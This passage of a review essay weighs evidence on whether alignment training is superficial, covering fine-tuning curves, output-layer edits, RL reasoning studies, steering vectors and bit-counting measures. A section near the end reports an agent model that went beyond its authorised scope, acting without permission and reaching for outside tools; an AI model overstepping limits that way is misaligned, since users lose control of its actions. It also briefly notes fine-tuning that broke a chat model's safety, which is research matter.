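where P is the accuracy in per cent, D the number of examples, and a and b constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on the maths problems of GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, the whole training set. If a few examples were enough to bring out everything the model could do, the curve should have levelled off early.

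Coding scores nearly levelled off with Llama-3-8B. Its b for coding is 23.43, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by only 1.10, compared with 1.35 for maths. The fitted score rises from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000. A power law never becomes completely flat, so fitting one to every task makes maths and coding look more alike than they are. At least with this model, the claim that a few examples are enough is clearly wrong for maths but nearly right for coding. The weaker Llama-2-7B started much lower on coding and gained proportionally more.

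Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama 3 before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set, and had GPT-4o check each one for mistakes in format and in reasoning. The format hardly improved after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They add that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors, with an r² for maths on Llama-3-8B of 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for format. That is weak support, because the two values are close and each rests on only four versions of the model. The different speeds of learning are better evidence. The hypothesis seems to be right that models learn style from very few examples, but these models also learned to make fewer reasoning errors.

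In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. They measured both models' accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges.

| Test | Accuracy: LIMA examples | Accuracy: task examples | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
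| GSM8K maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the LIMA model was right less than a third as often, but the judge still preferred its answers almost every time. The judge did better on the two-step questions, so a win rate isn't always misleading. But GPT-4 also judged the maths and coding answers behind AlignEZ's net win rates, so those rates may reflect neater presentation more than better answers. The maths scores for PaLRS and LoReFT are based on the number of correct answers, so they don't have this problem.

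Someone who accepts the hypothesis could still reply that the base model already had the maths ability. Raghavendra and colleagues tested every model without examples in the prompt, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. The training solutions also showed the models how to break a problem into smaller questions, and learning to do that reliably may be different from learning mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this reading when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

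### Learning facts after pretraining

In the same paper, Raghavendra and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn new knowledge after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama-3-8B ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asks which artist had that year's most streamed song, and the two-step question asks who that artist's father is.

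They compared the base model with a copy they had fine-tuned on other two-step questions, which contained no news from after the cutoff. Each model then learned about the events either by training on the direct questions and their answers or from a description in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Source of the new facts | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Fine-tuned: direct | Fine-tuned: two-step |
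|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Training on the events raised the base model's direct score from 8% to 65%, so a model can acquire facts after pretraining. This refutes the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but not Zhou and colleagues' claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because 100 facts are very few compared with the number in a pretraining corpus.

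The earlier fine-tuning included none of the new facts, but it helped the model use them. When the prompt included the event, the fine-tuned model scored 71% on two-step questions and the base model scored 34%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning. However, the gap was also 37 points on direct questions, which need hardly any reasoning when the prompt contains the answer. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from learning to answer from the text provided.

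In an additional test, a base model fine-tuned on LIMA, with the event in its prompt, got 48% of the two-step questions right. General training in how to answer thus accounted for 14 of the 37 points, and the other 23 came only with practice on that kind of question. This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can teach more than an assistant's manner, but Raghavendra and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, not preference training.

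### Retraining only the output layer

Style and skill are hard to separate when fine-tuning can change every weight. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues restrict the change to one place. They freeze the base model and add a trainable matrix ΔW to W, the matrix that turns the final hidden state h into a score for each token:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

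The new output layer can change which word the model produces from what the lower layers have computed, but it cannot change how those layers process text. Chen and colleagues call whatever this layer can learn "superficial knowledge."

They train ΔW to imitate the aligned model. The loss is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position in the same text, which Qi and colleagues had only measured. Each possible token is weighted by the aligned model's probability for it, so the loss is largest where the edited model gives a low probability to a word that the aligned model would probably use. If the aligned model gives two possible openings 90% and 10% and the base model does the reverse, moving the base model to 80% and 20% cuts the loss from about 1.76 to 0.04. Because the target is the aligned model's predictions, ΔW should not pick up knowledge from outside that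 model.

The main experiment used Llama 2 in two sizes, with Meta's chat models as the aligned versions.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Toxicity score | Harmful replies | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 0 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 0 | 0% | 55% |
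| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0 | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer eliminated the unsafe replies in these tests. Across the two sizes combined, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. The share varied a good deal between models, and for maths it was only about 25% with Mistral-7B and 38% with a small Qwen model. The truthfulness test had just 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Chen and colleagues trained the layer on other questions from the four test datasets, which gave it an advantage over URIAL and LIMA, the simpler methods it beat on maths and truthfulness.

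The safety result supports the view that alignment is superficial. The base model's hidden states evidently separated harmful requests from maths problems well enough for a single linear layer to refuse the requests and answer the problems. The tests didn't measure the harder task of telling a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it, and they didn't include attempts to get around the refusals.

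Chen and colleagues illustrate the missing part of the maths gain with a question about a bakery. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55. The base model ignores the quantities and adds the three prices to get $203. The chat model calculates the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330 and correctly adds them to get $694. With the new output layer, the base model also explains what it needs to find, calculates the three amounts correctly and sets them out line by line, but it wrongly adds them up to $894.

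Although the total is wrong, the change of style improved the content of the answer as well as its presentation. The base model could already multiply 6 by 55 but hadn't done so. Once the output layer made it write out the steps, each step became part of the text it used to produce the next one. The error in the total is different, because to write 6 instead of 8 as the first digit, the model has to add three numbers, and most of that addition must happen in the lower layers. In another example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The edited model sets out its working just as neatly but leaves out "three times a week", and answers 180 metres instead of 540.

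Chen and colleagues also measured the remaining divergence at each position. The new layer brought it close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens but left more after that. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that alignment changes the opening most, and suggests that the smaller changes later in the response are harder to imitate.

A change can be superficial in this sense and still involve many parameters. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is about 2% of the model and about 500 times as many parameters as LoReFT trained for the same model. The layer's failure at addition also doesn't set a limit for representation edits in general, because an edit halfway up the network changes the input to all the layers above it and so could affect the calculation itself. A steering vector added to the final hidden state would face the same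 restriction as the output layer, since nothing below it changes.

The extracted style can also restore safety lost in later fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a dataset known to break its safety, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching an add-on they had extracted before this fine-tuning lowered the rate to 8%. They describe this as recovering 88% of the alignment effects, but 88 is the drop in percentage points, and about 92% of the lost safety was recovered. The MMLU score dropped by only one point. A URIAL prompt lowered the rate of harmful replies only to 93%.

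This repair used a different version of the add-on, which takes as input the model's scores for its most likely tokens instead of its hidden state, because fine-tuning may change what the hidden states mean. The same version, extracted from the 7B chat model, also cut the 13B base model's rate of harmful replies from 80% to 3% or less. Because the refusal style transfers so easily between models, it probably depends little on the details of either.

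### Bringing out abilities or adding them

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training the open OLMoE models, agrees with half of the hypothesis. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour already in the base model. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team arrives with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more during a season than between one chassis and the next. His own group raised OLMoE's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

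Lambert nevertheless calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on chat tests, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning can teach a base model to work through mathematics problems at length, and the model also scores higher on other reasoning tests. Lambert allows that the ability may have been latent in the pretrained model, but he considers the improvement too large to be a matter of style.

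He also replies to Raghavendra and colleagues. He grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know whether a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that pretraining already covered it. His main argument is that a few thousand problems should not be enough to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Developers once trained models on as many as 14 million worked maths examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets better results.

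This inference is plausible, but the number of problems understates the amount of training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from its own solutions, so a few thousand problems can produce far more training text than they contain. Lambert's idea of post-training is also broader than alignment training. It includes the high-quality web text that developers use near the end of pretraining, which could easily add knowledge. It is also hard to test whether an ability was latent before training. Without a way to distinguish latent abilities from absent ones, almost any successful training will look like elicitation.

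### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Researchers who study reasoning can partly test whether an ability was already latent in a model before reinforcement learning. They measure pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

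According to Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, an earlier study of the limits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards found just this pattern. They explain it through the training algorithm. GRPO, a common choice, samples a group of solutions to each problem, gives a reward of 1 to correct ones and 0 to the rest, and computes an advantage for each solution:

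A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the solution's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four solutions is correct, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58 and becomes less so. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The advantages are all zero (in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. The problems beyond a model's reach are therefore the ones from which it learns least.

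Cai and colleagues tested a way round this. They sampled 256 solutions from the model for each training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to ten rarely solved problems and ten unsolved ones, and the student trained on these 20 before reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. On three sets of competition maths, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8.

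On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has, and a little outside help can extend them. But the result fits Lambert's account almost as well. Three rounds used only about 60 teacher solutions, which seem too few to teach much mathematics. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving it on each attempt, and pass@256 cannot distinguish that from no chance. At least three of the five starting models had also been through alignment training, so they were not base models in the usual sense. Cai and colleagues mention other studies with more favorable results for reinforcement learning, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve.

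Steering vectors offer another test, since a vector can only use what the network already computes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories by their hidden states. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

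The base model then wrote the answer, with the reasoning model running beside it. The base model received a vector only when the two disagreed on the next token, and the reasoning model's hidden state determined which category's vector it received. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder set, in two versions of the experiment. One version used a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, and the other used a model trained to imitate a teacher's solutions.

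| Reasoning model's training | Test | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Imitating a teacher | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Imitating a teacher | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while acting on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate a teacher, it closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors. The 76% average also slightly overstates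 the method's success, because the smallest models had small gaps to close. For the two larger models, steering closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder tests.

This is impressive for a handful of vectors, but it does not show that an edit could replace the training. The steered model needs the reasoning model beside it to choose which vector to apply and when, and a developer who already has the reasoning model has little use for the steered one. When the researchers applied vectors from random categories, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When they applied vectors at random positions, recovery was 28% for a large model and below zero for a small one. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning teaches the model judgement about what to do next, which is neither a fact nor a style.

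Other experiments suggest that training changes how a model uses what it represents. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a steering vector, computed from a base model's hidden states, that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, meaning that it abandons a line of thought and tries another. The same vector does not make the base model backtrack, so the base model represents something relevant that only the trained model acts on. Venhoff and colleagues may have had more success in steering base models because they trained their vectors to produce the behaviour. Once a model can reason in this way, steering can make it do so more or less often. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed this for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, using 50 tasks and two models that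 had learned from a teacher model. However, more backtracking does not necessarily improve a model's reasoning.

A change that improves reasoning can also be very small. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which LoRA adapters of rank one, the lowest possible, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Such results count against the claim that alignment training teaches only style, but not against Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, which requires only that the change be short to describe.

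### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence comes from answers to single questions, but companies now also use models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Staying within scope is not obviously a matter of style, because an agent has to keep track of what the user has allowed and recognise when its next action would go further, perhaps after hundreds of earlier steps. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,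 describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. A base model has been trained on a great deal of text about permission, so Lambert could be right that alignment training only needs to bring out what the model already understands. But LIMA's success with 1,000 examples was in single answers and short conversations, so it gives little idea of how much training an agent would need.

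## What is measured when alignment is called superficial

Part of the disagreement between the three views comes from what each group counts. Zhou and colleagues count training examples, and LIMA needed 1,000. Wu and colleagues count parameters, and LoReFT trained about 260,000. Lin and colleagues count shifted tokens. Their method, URIAL, replaces training with a prompt of 1,011 tokens. Chen and colleagues ask how much of an aligned model's behaviour a new output layer can copy. There is no obvious way to compare 1,000 examples with 260,000 parameters, so two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the change is small.

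### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert most of these quantities into bits. In their definition, a task consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring function that rates an output for a given input. For school maths, an input is a word problem, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

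C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of school maths problems by itself would have to be very long, because it would need to understand English as well as do arithmetic. The conditional form of the definition lets the program use the weights θ of a language model without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, given θ) ≥ δ }

The information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the shortest program for the task without the model and the shortest program with it. If these lengths were 10 billion bits and 10,000 bits, the model would supply almost all the information the task requires.

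In this notation, Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is large, but C(T_δ | θ) is small if θ comes from a pretrained model. They don't specify how short a program must be or how well it must score, because they see no principled way to choose these thresholds. Instead, they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

Their programs are Python scripts, and code libraries don't count towards the length. Some programs contain a prompt, others contain training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and others contain an already trained adapter, stored at 16 bits per parameter. For prompts and examples, the researchers count the length after compressing the text with the model. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with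 a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples that the model predicts well therefore add little to the length.

A program's length doesn't reflect the work needed to find it or the computation needed to run it. For the instruction-following task, for instance, the training answers came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and none of that work adds to the program's length. A developer choosing between an edit and preference training cares about labelling and computing time, and a short program may still require a lot of either.

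### How short the programs are

The experiments used three open base models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without any help, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Much of that program is probably routine code. Most of the shortest programs contained a prompt, and the script for running one takes 3,704 bits. If this program also contained a prompt, the prompt took only about 650 bits. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

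Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. The last six points therefore took a program more than 270 times as long as the first, and the largest programs did not do much better.

Instruction following needed even longer programs. It was tested with IFEval, where each request comes with rules that a computer can check, such as using only lower case or avoiding commas. The models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This is surprising if style is supposed to be the easy part, because the rules concern the form of an answer and require hardly any knowledge. In a second set of measurements, Olmo3-7B needed about 25 million bits for its best IFEval score and 5 million for its best GSM8K score. The comparison is rough because best scores on the two tests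 are not equivalent, but it suggests that a change can be superficial without being especially small.

The second set of measurements compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while after pretraining the best program reached 67.6%. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% and made the programs needed for high scores much shorter. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better. Before post-training, SmolLM3 kept improving at maths until the program reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all the model's weights.

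Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach, which agrees with Lambert's description of post-training as elicitation. However, both models' post-training data included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, so part of the effect may come from practice on these two tasks. The result also counts against dispensing with post-training, because replacing what it does would apparently take a program of megabytes or more.

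### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected that scores keep rising as fine-tuning examples are added. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program only has to reach a high score, not the highest possible one, and that some tasks may need any amount of information for the last few points. This is fair to the original hypothesis, which did not say that performance would level off after a few examples. But without a fixed program length or score, the new version is hard to refute, because a supporter can correctly cite 72.2% for half a kilobyte while a critic correctly cites the megabytes needed for the best scores.

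Chen and colleagues concluded that maths is not superficial because a new output layer recovered only part of the chat models' gain. The reply is that training the output layer gives neither short programs nor high scores, and that there is no reason to call only linear changes superficial. The point about length is correct, since the output layer of Llama-2-7B takes 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. But Chen and colleagues wanted to know what alignment can change without touching the lower layers, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

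Counting bits can also reveal mistakes in arguments for the hypothesis. BitDelta, an earlier method, compresses the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and the paper presents this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is 3 billion bits. The maths training set takes only 30 million, so a program that contained the examples and repeated the training would be a hundred times shorter.

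### Upper bounds and other ways of counting

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so every measured length is only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a few examples with a few trained parameters, but failed. The programs may already be close to the shortest possible, or this method may just be a poor one. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they can't calculate how much information the model contributes.

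A reinforcement learning result suggests that much shorter descriptions are sometimes possible. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Their method mixes the main directions of each weight matrix using fixed random matrices. The 13 numbers set the mixture and are shared across the network, so they change weights throughout the model. A complete program would also need a script far longer than 208 bits.

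Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because an example solution contains many irrelevant details of wording, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them all. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, but that bit is relevant to the task.

This result calls for caution because the model had already been through alignment training and may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A Llama model needed about 500 parameters to reach 85%. The starting score also depends on how one runs the test. Another table in the same paper gives it as 88.2%, which would leave little room for improvement on GSM8K. The gain on MATH500, a harder set, is more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% after full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues theorize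 that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

One can also measure how much a particular training run adds to a model, rather than how briefly one could describe the result. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model trains on it. They then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

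EDL = Σ (bits for answer i before training on it − average bits for a new answer at the end)

Suppose four training answers take 6, 4, 2 and 2 bits to encode in turn, and the finished model needs 2 bits for each new answer. The excess description length is then 14 − 8 = 6 bits. If the answers were random, the model would learn nothing that helped with new ones, and the excess would be close to zero. This measure subtracts whatever remains unpredictable after training, whereas a program that contains training examples has to include every accidental detail of their wording.

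The measure is meant to distinguish bringing out a latent ability from teaching a new one, which Lambert considered hard to do. In Donoway and colleagues' toy models, learning a format produces a brief effect early in training that is distinct from acquiring a capability. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to language models, reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability. If this result holds up, the measure tests the hypothesis better than counting examples does, because two sets of 1,000 examples can teach very different amounts.

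### The size of a steering vector

A steering vector for a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The table compares this size with some of the other methods. It counts scripts only where it gives the length of a whole program.

| Description of the change | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Program that raises Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K | 4,358 |
| URIAL's prompt of 1,011 tokens, uncompressed | 15,000 |
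| One steering vector of 4,096 numbers | 65,536 |
| Program that raises Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K | 1.2 million |
| One vector for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 million |
| LoReFT for Llama-2-7B | 4.2 million |
| New output layer for Llama-2-7B | 2.1 billion |

A single steering vector is longer than a short prompt and shorter than a typical trained adapter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test steering vectors, so their curves don't show what score one would reach. With the methods they tested, programs of 100,000 bits still left the pretrained models far below their best scores, but a vector of similar length might do better or worse.

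The closest measurement comes from Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025). In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, they trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and left the original weights unchanged. This raised the Llama-3.1-8B base model's score on GSM8K from 1.08% to 70.36%, compared with 74.24% for a LoRA adapter and 76.49% for full fine-tuning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the vectors reached 22.05% and full fine-tuning reached 27.39%.

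The starting score of 1.08% exaggerates the gain in mathematics, because an answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, which a base model has little reason to use. The alignment-trained version of the same model rose from 66.03% to 87.22%, both with vectors and with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues infer that the reasoning skills were already in the network, but they say this inference assumes that a vector can only amplify existing features. The vectors were also trained using answers that a computer could check, so the experiment doesn't show that they could be trained to match human preferences.

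A vector may need even less outside information than its length suggests. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes vectors trained on the majority answer among the model's own attempts instead of the correct answer. On 4,500 MATH problems not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. The length of an edit limits how much information it can store, but it does not show how much a developer had to supply, since here the information about which answers were right came from the model itself.

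### What a low count of shifted tokens leaves out

The second premise of the argument for lightweight edits is that a small change in the output is also a small change inside the model. The usual evidence that the output changes little is the low share of shifted tokens. But Lin and colleagues measured this share by having the base model continue the aligned model's reply, including every shifted token so far. They remark that the base model can answer fluently once it has the opening "Thank you for asking! The". A low share therefore means that the base model could write most of the reply if something else supplied the shifted tokens.

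An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an aligned model writes a reply of 200 tokens, 14 of which are shifted. The base model gives each of those 14 a probability of 0.05 and is certain of the other 186. It agrees with the aligned model on 93% of the tokens, but the probability that it would write the whole reply by itself is

0.05¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁹

which is less than one in a million million million. The base model could still write a different reply that was just as good, so this number doesn't measure the difference in quality. But untuned Llama 2's very low win rate in Hewitt and colleagues' tests suggests that good alternatives are not very common.

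*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, directly tests how much the shifted tokens matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, named DAPO and SimpleRL after their training recipes. They compared each trained model's predictions with the base model's along the trained model's own solutions to competition maths problems, much as Lin and colleagues had done for ordinary requests. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

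They then let the base model write the solutions and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing a small fraction of the tokens gradually recovered the gains from training. In the opposite experiment, inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. A small fraction of tokens can therefore account for the entire benefit of training, and a figure of 2% or 17% doesn't measure how much those tokens matter.

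These tokens include ordinary function words, words used in reasoning and fragments of equations, so they are not simply matters of style. Numerals and operators mostly stay the same. The word "the" is shifted in some places but not in most, so a list of typical shifted words would not show where to intervene. The training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model, which supports the idea that it brings out existing abilities. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so the low counts are not a general feature of post-training, at least on hard maths problems.

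### Few tokens, few bits and a single direction

Even if a count of shifted tokens captured the whole effect of training, it would not show that editing the model's representations could reproduce that effect. Training might shift few tokens, have an effect that can be described in few bits, or change hidden states along a single direction, but none of these implies either of the others.

In the example of the 200-token reply, each shifted token takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3, bits to specify, so all 14 take about 60 bits. That is very little for one reply, but an assistant answers many different prompts, and if the right choices followed no pattern, a million such replies would take about 60 million bits. The change is small only if a short rule produces the right choices for every prompt, and counting tokens can't show whether such a rule exists.

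Suppose a shop trains a model to put the right discount code in emails to its 10,000 customers, and each code is a random number from 0 to 999. If the model treats each code as a single token, only one token in a 200-token email has to change. But each code takes about 10 bits, so the whole list takes about 100,000 bits, which is more than a 65,536-bit steering vector can store. Alignment training presumably has more pattern to it than a list of random codes, but showing this requires evidence other than the number of shifted tokens.

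A short description can also change almost every token, as when a few words instruct a model to reply in French instead of English. It also doesn't have to correspond to one direction in the hidden states. Hewitt and colleagues' penalty on repeated tokens takes only a line or two of code, but a fixed vector at the end of the network can't reproduce it. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained alter weight matrices throughout the network, and their results don't imply that adding one vector would do the same.

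Conversely, an edit along a single direction can have a large effect on the output. La Cava and Tagarelli found that steering too strongly along the same direction made every model worse. At full precision, a direction also takes about fifteen times as many bits as the program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, so it is not an especially short description.

Testing the second premise therefore requires comparing the models' hidden states before and after preference training to see whether they differ in the same direction from one prompt to the next.

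## Whether preference training itself acts as a small internal shift

If preference training moves a model's hidden states by much the same vector on every prompt, a developer could measure that vector once and add it to the hidden states of a model that hasn't had the training. If training instead changes how the model computes its hidden states, the shift will vary from prompt to prompt, and a fixed vector can't reproduce it. Most experiments on this question use DPO and compare the same model before and after training.

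### What a direction can explain

Researchers who report a direction for alignment may have shown any of three things.

- The direction correlates with the change. Hidden states move along it during training, but this alone doesn't show that the movement affects the model's answers.
- The direction reproduces part of the behaviour. Adding it to the original model makes the answers more like those of the trained model.
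- The direction accounts for all of the behaviour. Adding it has the same effect as training on every kind of prompt, and removing it from the trained model undoes the training completely.

An edit can fully replace preference training only if a direction accounts for all of the behaviour that training produces. A direction can correlate strongly with the shifts from training and still miss much of that behaviour. Suppose training shifts hidden states by (3, 1) on dangerous requests and by (3, −1) on harmless ones, where the first number stands for politeness and the second for the tendency to refuse. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is (3, 0). Each shift has a cosine of 0.95 with the average, where 1 would mean that they point in exactly the same direction. But adding (3, 0) makes the model politer without making it more likely to refuse dangerous requests or less likely to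 refuse harmless ones.

### DPO as a shift along one vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim. They argue that DPO moves hidden states along a single vector and so teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". Their derivation starts from the relation that *MetaSteer* also uses, between the final hidden state h and the model's stored vectors e for the two answers:

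log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = ⟨h, v⟩, where v = e(preferred) − e(rejected)

DPO's loss depends on the model only through this gap. Its gradient with respect to h is therefore

∇L = −β (1 − q) v

where q is the probability that DPO currently gives to a labeler choosing the preferred answer. Training follows the negative gradient, so it pushes h along v. The size of the push depends on how well the model already ranks the pair, but the direction does not.

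The result depends on several assumptions, including that each answer is a single token with a single hidden state, although real answers have many tokens.

Another assumption is that different pairs have similar vectors. Suppose the preferred and rejected tokens of one pair have stored vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so v is (1, −1). If another pair has (1, 1) and (0, 0), its v is (1, 1). These two directions are perpendicular, so pushing a state along the first doesn't change the gap for the second pair. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's updates stay within a few directions only if the vectors cluster around a few qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty.

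The derivation also describes a push on the hidden state, but DPO adjusts weights. A weight change that moves the state along v on one prompt may move it in a different direction on another. Finally, the derivation requires the stored vectors to stay fixed, as they did in these experiments. Otherwise, DPO could widen the gap by changing them instead of the hidden states.

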